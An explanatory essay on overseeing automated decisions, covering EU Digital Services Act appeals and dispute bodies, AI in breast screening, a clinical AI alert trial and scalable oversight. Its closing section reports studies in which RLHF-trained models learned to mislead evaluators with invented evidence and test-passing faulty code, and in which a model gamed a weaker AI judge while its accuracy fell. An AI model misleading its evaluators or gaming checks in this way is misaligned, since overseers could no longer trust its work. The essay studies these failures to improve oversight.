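Suppose a platform's software removes a photographer's picture as pornography. The platform must send her a statement of reasons, and she can complain to the platform under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026) reminded the European Commission that platforms may not decide such complaints by automated means alone. Like other rules of this kind, this one doesn't prevent human reviewers from approving the software's decisions without examining them.

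Under Article 21 she can also go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven of these bodies. All are free for users, and the platform pays the costs whoever wins. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith. The photographer can still take the platform to court.

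People who report a post can appeal through the same steps if the platform leaves it up. This lets appeals catch mistakes in someone's favor, which they usually miss. A borrower won't contest a loan that a bank approved by mistake, and nobody else is in a position to. The author of a threat won't ask a platform to delete it either, but the person threatened can.

### How many decisions people appeal

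In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Most moderation decisions are never appealed. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million records from eight platforms in the EU's transparency database over 100 days. At that pace, the eight platforms would have filed about 2.6 billion records in two years, and 165 million appeals would be about 6% of that. The true share is probably lower, because the appeals also concern other platforms, whose decisions are missing from the 2.6 billion.

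The share varies greatly with the kind of decision. The table uses figures from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of 2025. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concern earlier decisions.

| What Facebook removed or closed | Number | Complaints per 100 decisions | Share of complaints that succeeded | Share of decisions reversed after a complaint |
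|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary posts | 23.8 million | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3% |
| Posts with nudity | 2.9 million | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Hateful posts | 0.9 million | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Posts that broke cybersecurity rules | 1.6 million | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0% |
| Accounts | 108.7 million | 3.5 | 23% | 0.8% |

On other platforms, the share of decisions appealed ranges from about one in seven to almost none. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025 and decided 15.4 million complaints, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. The complaints equal about 14% of the removals, but the share appealed is lower if some complaints were about closed accounts or rejected reports. Sellers and other users of Google Shopping appealed less than 0.07% of its automated decisions in the first half of 2025, according to Google's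 *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

Human review can be practical when few people appeal. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and closed 108.7 million accounts in those six months. Reviewing each case for one minute would take 2.2 million hours. Reviewing only the 6.1 million complaints about those decisions at the same pace would take about 101,000 hours, or the work of about 110 people over the six months.

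By complaining, users also pick out cases that are more likely to contain errors, without knowing anything about how the software works. Facebook reversed its decision in 27% of these complaints, so there is an error in roughly one in four of the cases a reviewer sees. Rarity is therefore less likely to make reviewers miss errors, as it did for the radiologists in routine screening.

### What a reversal rate can show

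Reversal rates differ widely between platforms. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions in 39% of them. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok, 67% at Amazon, 90% at Google Shopping and 94% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. In its own report for the previous half-year, Google gave a rate of 71% for Google Shopping, already far above the rates at social media platforms.

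It would be a mistake to conclude that SHEIN's moderation is ten times worse than YouTube's. The reversal rate depends on who complains as well as on how often the platform is wrong. If reviewers judge every complaint correctly, then

reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

Here *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* is the share of wrongly treated people who complain, and *r* is the share of rightly treated people who complain. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong and 20% of the people affected complain. If 5% of rightly treated people also complain, the platform will reverse 17% of complaints. If only 0.5% of them do, it will reverse 68%, although its software is equally accurate in both cases.

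Facebook's figures show how misleading the success rate of appeals can be. Appeals against removals on cybersecurity grounds succeeded eight times as often as appeals against removals for hate speech, yet Facebook restored 2.5% of the removed posts in both categories. Users appealed hate speech removals far more often, and most of those appeals failed.

The share of all decisions that a platform reverses is more informative, but it is closer to a lower bound on the error rate than an estimate of it. It leaves out errors that nobody contested and valid complaints that the reviewer rejected. It can also include a few correct decisions, since Meta notes that not every restored post was removed in error.

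As with credit files, estimating the error rate requires checks that don't depend on complaints. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of wrong removals worldwide at about one in ten. If that rate also held for Facebook in the EU earlier that year, about 2.4 million of the 23.8 million removals were wrong. Facebook restored 786,000 posts after complaints, so appeals corrected at most about a third of the errors and left about 1.6 million posts wrongly removed. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different periods and regions.

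A third is still a good result for an appeals process, and well above the 6.3% in the invented bank example. Two likely reasons are that users know at once that something has happened and can judge it without asking for a file. But even though complaining was quick and free, most of the errors probably remained.

Checking random samples is especially important for comparing groups. Meta publishes the share of automated decisions on Facebook posts that it later reversed, by language. Maltese had the highest share, at 24.7%, and Irish one of the lowest, at 6.3%. Google measured the accuracy of automated moderation on Google Maps by having people re-evaluate random samples. Accuracy was again worst for Maltese, at 72%, but Irish was second worst, at 76%. Facebook's software may handle Irish better than Google's does, or people who post in Irish may rarely appeal, in which case Facebook's low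 reversal rate would hide poor moderation.

People who report posts succeed less often on appeal than people who write them. Facebook removed the post in about 10% of complaints from users whose reports it had rejected, compared with a 35% success rate for users whose own posts it had removed. *Rights Without Reach* (2025) describes a test in which the organisation HateAid reported illegal content to large platforms and appealed when they refused to act. According to the results Arimont cites, 24% of HateAid's internal complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025, and 57% of the illegal content was gone after HateAid had tried every remedy. HateAid chose the posts and judged for itself that they were illegal, so its figures don't measure the platforms' overall error rate, but they do suggest that a determined and knowledgeable complainant can still lose most of the time.

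### Taking the dispute outside

Very few users appeal beyond the platform. By Maynard's count, users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the same period, roughly 1,800 for each outside dispute. Many users may not know these bodies exist. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, called them "Europe's best-kept-secret", according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025).

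Tech Policy Press (2025) reports that Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board. It handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. When a dispute qualifies, the centre asks the platform for the post and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the post doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision, in which the user wins without anyone examining the case. This doesn't apply to posts that are still online, because the centre can view them through the user's link.

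Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre made 10,285 decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the user's favour | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of these cases, but four out of five of those wins were defaults, which are evidence of whether the platforms cooperated rather than whether they moderated well. When the centre saw the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. If it had been able to review every case, the overturn rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 88%.

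The 59% is also an average of very different disputes. The centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of decisions to remove one and 35% of account suspensions. It can often view posts that are still online, so disputes about them dominate the average. About half of all reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up. Three campaign groups, which presumably chose strong cases, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68% of them. The 59% is therefore a poor guide to whether a person with a suspended account is right. Suspensions were the most common kind of dispute, with more than 5,000 that qualified, but the centre saw the content in fewer than 150.

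More recent figures need the same care. From October 2025 to September 2026, the centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Platforms may have become worse at moderation, but the mix of cases had also changed. The centre had begun to accept disputes about scams, which soon became the largest group, and it found violations in 86% of them.

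User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has similar results. In 2025 it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases and in 72.1% of those it reviewed on substance, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights. Of the disputes over restricted content in which the platform should have sent the material, User Rights decided 66% without the necessary information, nearly always for the user.

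### Winning without getting the post back

A win helps the user only if the platform acts on it. User Rights calculates how often platforms end up handling content as it recommended. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change. In cases where User Rights sided with the complainant, the rate was 69% at TikTok and below 7% at Meta.

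Appeals Centre Europe seldom learns whether platforms carry out its decisions. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out. After a Champions League match in March 2026, a non-profit organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The centre sided with the organisation in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments stayed up.

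Some people do get a real remedy. A Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The centre found that the blurred image complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it the following March. The centre takes 65 days on average. Waits this long may be tolerable for a work of art, but not for a post about a demonstration that is days away.

Platforms give various reasons for not sending content. In suspension cases, the centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, and platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it. YouTube said in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, but the two have since reached an agreement and YouTube has sent its first cases. Some of these problems are genuine, as Eder and colleagues note that platforms can struggle to trace their own decisions from start to finish. A platform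 could avoid much of this by storing the post with the decision and releasing it automatically when a dispute opens.

But the rules give platforms little reason to make the effort. If a platform ignores a dispute in the EU, it formally loses, but the account stays closed. A US credit bureau, by contrast, has to delete a disputed entry that it can't verify in time.

The original plan gave platforms a stronger incentive. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which people played a game that imitated content moderation. Access to an outside dispute body made the platforms in the game more accurate. The body's decisions were binding, and complainants paid a noticeable fee. If they won, the platform refunded the fee and paid the body. The final law made decisions non-binding and the users' fee optional. Because users choose the body, those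 that charge lose business to the free ones, and users' fees have fallen to zero.

Sullivan and colleagues, who write from experience with an industry group whose members pay for the disputes, argue that the present arrangement rewards quantity over quality. The experiment does show that we can't assume the current system will improve accuracy, since it lacks two features of the system that worked. But a fee for users would also deter people with valid complaints and little money. A better remedy might be to charge platforms extra whenever they withhold the content. The money should go to the regulator, because a dispute body that received it would earn more from cases where the content was withheld than from cases it reviewed.

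The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies. The problems it lists include fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

### Suspending people who complain too much

People can complain for free even when they have no case, so Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. Platforms suspended only 438 users for unfounded reports about other people's content.

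YouTube decided 7.0 million complaints in that period, so it imposed about one suspension for every five complaints. YouTube may attract an unusually large number of people who appeal everything, which would also explain why it reverses so few decisions. But careless review could produce the same numbers. If YouTube wrongly rejects someone's complaints, their persistence will look like abuse, and suspending them will remove evidence of the mistake. An outside reviewer could distinguish between the two explanations by re-examining a random sample of the complaints that led to suspensions.

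An organisation that receives many weak complaints could move repeat complainants to the back of the queue before it stops reviewing their complaints altogether. This protects reviewers' time, and someone who is right on the sixth attempt still gets a hearing.

### Trained moderators

Besides letting users appeal, platforms train the people who judge content. Meta says its reviewers receive extensive training when they start and regular tests afterwards. Those who handle allegedly illegal content train for several weeks, with specific lessons on subjects such as defamation. Software can highlight slurs for them and explain regional terms. Google offers training on particular subjects to employees who handle sensitive material and requires them to take a course on its psychological effects.

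These descriptions show that the companies invest in training, but not how many errors it prevents. To measure that, a platform would have to test reviewers who had taken a particular course and reviewers who hadn't on the same posts, and record how long they spent on each post. It should also report how often two trained reviewers agree. If they disagree on one post in five, some of the decisions overturned on appeal will have depended on which reviewer read the post first.

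Some indirect evidence suggests that training changes reviewers' judgement. Meta's estimates of how much nudity, violence and bullying people saw on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples behind the estimates. The new labels may well be more accurate. But if reviewers' labels also determine which removals count as wrong, new training could change a platform's measured error rate even if its software stays the same.

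Meta plans to rely less on human reviewers. In 2025 it reported that new language models detected fake celebrity accounts better than either its existing software or its human reviewers, and said it would reserve human expertise for the most sensitive and difficult cases. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 by August. Users benefit if the models make fewer errors, but the remaining staff will still have to help decide millions of complaints a year.

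### Experts and crowds

The DSA also provides a comparison between expert and ordinary overseers. National regulators can designate organisations with relevant expertise as trusted flaggers, whose reports platforms must prioritise. In the first half of 2025, trusted flaggers sent Facebook 401 reports of illegal content, and 79% led to a removal. Ordinary users and companies sent about 654,000, and 19% led to a removal or restriction.

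The trusted flaggers' advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Meta left out 339 of their reports because it couldn't tell whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram, and none of those led to action. Including them would lower the trusted flaggers' success rate to 43%. Also, most of the reports Meta did count from them were about fraud, whereas ordinary users often reported defamation, which is harder to judge from a post alone.

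The ordinary reports nevertheless led to action about 127,000 times, compared with 317 for the experts. Several people may have reported the same post, so the number of posts may be smaller, but the difference is still huge. A platform that accepted only the experts' reports because they were more accurate would miss nearly everything the public finds. It makes more sense to accept reports from everyone and use expertise to decide which ones are right.

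Crowds can also do some of the judging. Community Notes let users add context to public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and the Oversight Board has agreed to advise on expanding them worldwide, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. If 15 people each judge a post correctly 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 89% of the time. They don't need training or knowledge of the platform's software.

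The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that people make errors independently. Fifteen people who share a political outlook may all make the same mistake, and 15 people who can't read Amharic will all fail to recognise an Amharic song lyric. Crowds also can't judge what they can't see. Users can add a note to a misleading post that is still online, but if the platform wrongly removes a photograph, it still depends on the photographer to complain.

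## Second opinions: the evidence from medicine

A second opinion is a separate judgement on the same case by another person or system, compared with the first. Shared blind spots weaken it, just as they weaken a crowd's verdict. Much of the best evidence comes from breast screening. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the programmes learn within a few years which women had cancer.

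### Who reads first

In independent double reading, neither radiologist sees the other's answer. If they disagree, a third reader or a short meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step that British clinics call arbitration. AI can replace one of the two readers. It can also serve as a safety net, raising an alert only after a person makes a decision that looks wrong. Or the AI can answer first and a person can check its answer, as the loan officer checks her scores.

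If two officers refuse the same application without seeing each other's answers, their agreement is evidence that the refusal is right. It is weaker evidence if the second officer read the first one's verdict before opening the file, because she may have followed it, as AI-trained physicians followed planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. Even double reading isn't always independent, because the second reader in Britain sometimes knows what the first decided, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026).

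A poor first reading can also carry over into the final decision. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared cases that an AI had read first with cases that a radiologist had read first. The second reader's final decision was right 80.8% of the time after the AI and 85.0% after a radiologist. In ordinary screening, an estimated 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled if the AI read first, compared with 168 if a radiologist did. The AI was also the less accurate first reader (74.0% against 84.5%), so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether people defer more to AI. But the second readers evidently didn't remove all of the AI's extra false alarms.

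### How much a second reader adds

Suppose the first reader misses a share *a* of all errors and the second misses a share *b*. The share that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The first term is the share both would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second is the extra share due to correlated errors, those both tend to make on the same cases. The correlation *r* is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when two equally good readers miss exactly the same cases.

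If each reader misses 20% of errors, both miss 4% when *r* is 0 and 12% when *r* is 0.5. If a bank makes 2,000 wrong decisions, the first reader misses 400. The second catches 320 of those if *r* is 0, leaving 80 unnoticed, but only 160 if *r* is 0.5, leaving 240.

A weaker second reader can be the better choice if their misses are unrelated to the first reader's. If the first reader misses 20% of errors and the second independently misses 40%, both miss 8%. Similarly, a loan officer from another branch may add more than an equally skilled colleague who trained alongside the first officer.

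A bank can estimate *r* by planting known errors and having both readers judge the files separately. If each misses 20 of 100 planted errors and they miss 12 in common, *r* is 0.5. With just 100, chance could easily shift the number missed in common to anywhere from 6 to 18, so the bank would need several hundred errors before using the result to choose between two second readers.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway's screening programme whose mammograms two radiologists had scored independently. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of these cases (23%) one radiologist had seen nothing suspicious. A single reader would have missed roughly half of those 697. Another 911 women had interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Both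 radiologists had passed the mammograms of 735 of these women as normal.

If every interval cancer counts as a miss, each radiologist missed about 29% of cancers and both missed about 19%, so *r* is about 0.5. But many interval cancers weren't visible at screening. In earlier reviews, experts who knew about the cancer could see it on only 20% to 25% of the screening images. Counting a quarter of the interval cancers as misses lowers *r* to about 0.2.

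The Norwegian radiologists discussed every case that either had found suspicious, and dismissed many of them. Women whose cases were dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both radiologists had initially cleared. So a doubt can be informative even after others have overruled it, and an organisation could recheck such cases sooner.

### Adding AI to breast screening

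US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography in 1998. It marks suspicious spots so that the radiologist looks at them again. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that adoption stayed below 5% at first, then rose sharply when Medicare, the public insurer, began to pay more for scans read with CAD. One of the largest comparisons, covering 271 radiologists and 323,973 women, found no improvement in accuracy with CAD.

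A small early test in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* suggests why. The software marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With its help, 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of cancer-free cases, up from 17%. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by *d′*, was 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. The marks were so common that they made the radiologists more suspicious overall but did not improve their judgment.

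Newer systems are far more selective. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, tested one of them. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. This reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

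Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The results are therefore compatible with an increase in interval cancers of up to 18%, which is within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance.

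Counting the extra cancers found at screening can overstate the benefit of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. But interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Doctors would presumably have found many of the other extra cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

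The radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's marks, so the trial is evidence for the arrangement as a whole, not for independent reading. Its most transferable idea is to reserve second human opinions for the riskiest cases.

A better second reader helps only if the people who settle disagreements can recognise when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI in place of the second human reader on old cases from two British centres. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to settle 8,732 disputed or suspicious cases. Overall accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, and reading time fell by an estimated 40%, even though arbitrations rose by 53%.

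Before arbitration, the AI or the first radiologist had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer.

They also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, so they weren't simply being stubborn. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place, where an arbiter would have found nothing. Many of the women also had earlier mammograms, which the readers could compare with the new one but the AI didn't analyse.

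An AI safety net checks a scan after the radiologist has judged it. In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software that raises an alert when a radiologist passes a scan the AI considers highly suspicious. In 260,739 screenings with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, a high yield in a population where about six women in 1,000 have cancer. However, the second radiologist reading the scan might have found some of the 204 without the alert. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the comparison with ordinary screening is less reliable than in a randomised trial.

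The same software tagged 59% of the scans as normal in advance. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan with this tag and 30 seconds on one the AI left unclassified. This saves time, but it means radiologists look least carefully at the scans where only they could catch the AI's misses. A tag like this could make their errors more correlated with the AI's.

### AI Consult: better notes, uncertain benefit

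Breast screening involves one question about one kind of image, but clinicians at a clinic in Nairobi see everything from colds to malaria, often with no specialist to ask. Penda Health, a network of such clinics, uses a safety net called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads the notes as the clinician types them. A green signal means the model has found no problem, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but need not follow.

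Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the case of Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri didn't need to know how the AI worked, because she could check the boy's heart herself with a stethoscope.

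*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 clinics. The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own. The researchers assigned 52 of them to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

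Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. Care probably did improve somewhat, but clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The trial found no significant improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the care of high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition.

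The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the group with the tool.

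The result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Some clinicians may have known something about the patient that wasn't in the notes, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases. In this trial, clinicians' main mistake with red alerts was neglecting good advice.

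An earlier study of a nearly identical version of the tool looks more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. A random half of the clinicians at each clinic had the tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a record came from found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Eight days later, 3.8% of that group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI funded this study and helped analyse it, but had no such role in the later trial.

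The two studies are compatible. Both found better records, and neither established that patients recovered better. In the earlier study, managers coached clinicians to use the tool, whereas the trial introduced no new incentives. The trial also began only four days after the earlier study ended. Penda had only about 100 clinical officers, so the trial's control group probably included many who had just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate its effect.

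### Alerts that people stop reading

Clinicians who see many useless alerts tend to start ignoring all of them, which is known as alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A high override rate may be reasonable if most alerts are irrelevant. The sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested in Michigan would have raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

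Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. This avoided unwanted alerts, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The second version checked every visit automatically, so its designers had to keep it from interrupting too often. They reserved red alerts for serious problems, such as missing vital signs, after finding that red appeared too often for minor gaps in a patient's history. They also fixed a fault that triggered a new alert when a clinician acknowledged an old one.

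Timing mattered too. The designers first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on to the next, and responds in under three seconds on average.

Even so, the alerts changed little at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Managers then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked among their colleagues. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Korom and colleagues can't say how much of the drop was due to coaching and how much to technical fixes. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved had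 slipped back by the end of the study.

A target like this rewards agreement with the AI, which isn't the same as good care. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment signal was red and in 34% of those where it was green. For diagnostic tests, the error rates were nearly the same, at 29% after red and 31% after green. A manager who treats green as proof that a visit went well would miss many errors.

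### When the overseer can't judge either opinion

Njeri could examine the baby and the British arbiters could look at the mammogram, but an overseer who can't judge the case has only two conflicting answers. Lu, Wang and Yin studied a mild version of this problem in three experiments with online workers (*Does More Advice Help?*, 2024). Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them.

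In the first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with another worker's. Those who saw the second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, decisions took longer, and people became more confident in the decisions they got right. A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

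Some of these second opinions were poor. In one condition, the other workers agreed with the AI only 30% of the time. Since the AI was right on 75% of the reviews, those workers could have been right on at most 55%, which is barely better than guessing. People became more sceptical of the AI even when the second opinion gave them little reason to, but this doesn't show that good second opinions are useless.

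In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong AI answers and did not reject more right ones, but only when the other workers usually agreed with the AI. This is weaker evidence, because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't. Optional advice also can't help an overseer who is confidently wrong and sees no reason to ask.

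Suppose a bank's scoring system is right 98% of the time, a second opinion is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the system will be right about 84% of the time. An officer who can't judge the case herself should therefore side with the system, but if she always does, the second opinion never changes the decision. It becomes useful when she has other ways to respond to a disagreement, such as asking the applicant for a document that settles the question or passing the file to someone with more time and skill.

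The gain from passing cases on can be large. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, the overseer caught 1,200 of 2,000 errors but also overrode 4,900 correct outputs. The table shows what happens if the bank treats her 6,100 overrides as doubts and sends them to an arbiter who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right decisions made wrong | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
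| System alone | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Overseer's overrides take effect | 1,200 | 4,900 | 5,700 |
| Arbiter who is right 75% of the time | 900 | 1,225 | 2,325 |
| Arbiter who is right 90% of the time | 1,080 | 490 | 1,410 |

The arbiter has to be right in just over 80% of these cases to improve on the system alone. This is more realistic for her than for the first overseer. About one in five of the files she sees contains an error, compared with one in 50 overall, and she can spend longer on each. At ten minutes a file, the 6,100 cases would take about 1,000 hours. The arbiter shouldn't know which answer came from the system until she has recorded her own, or she may repeat its mistakes.

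The bank would still need 5,000 hours for the first reading of all 100,000 files. As in the Swedish trial, it could reserve second opinions for the riskiest decisions, such as refusals just below the cut-off. It should also get second opinions on a random sample of the rest, because otherwise nobody would notice if the system started making confident mistakes on files that looked safe.

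## AI help for people overseeing more capable AI

The arbiter who settles disagreements at the bank is useful because she can usually work out the right decision after ten minutes with a file. For some tasks, nobody at the bank could do that even in ten weeks. Suppose the bank asks an AI system to write new scoring software. The system produces 4,000 lines of code, and a manager who can't program has to accept or reject it. If the system programs better than anyone the bank could hire, no training course will enable the manager or her colleagues to judge the code without help.

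Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Many of its methods rely on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. Green argued the opposite about risk scores. Both can be true, because a loan file, unlike a completed sudoku, doesn't contain everything needed to check the answer.

### When approval rewards convincing errors

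Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the models were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers about the passages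 that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

These models were small even for 2024, and the programming model earned its reward by passing two very simple tests, which stood in for human ratings. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems. But the same problem appears in newer work that uses an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems to satisfy a weaker AI judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

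People also still judge by appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A manager who accepts whichever program has the most thorough documentation would also be judging by appearances.

### Critiques: a second opinion on the answer

Another AI can help the manager by looking for faults. After the first system writes the program, this critic reads the task and the program, judges whether the program is correct, and gives reasons. The manager checks those reasons and decides. If the critic names an input that makes the program fail, she can run the program on that input without reading any code.

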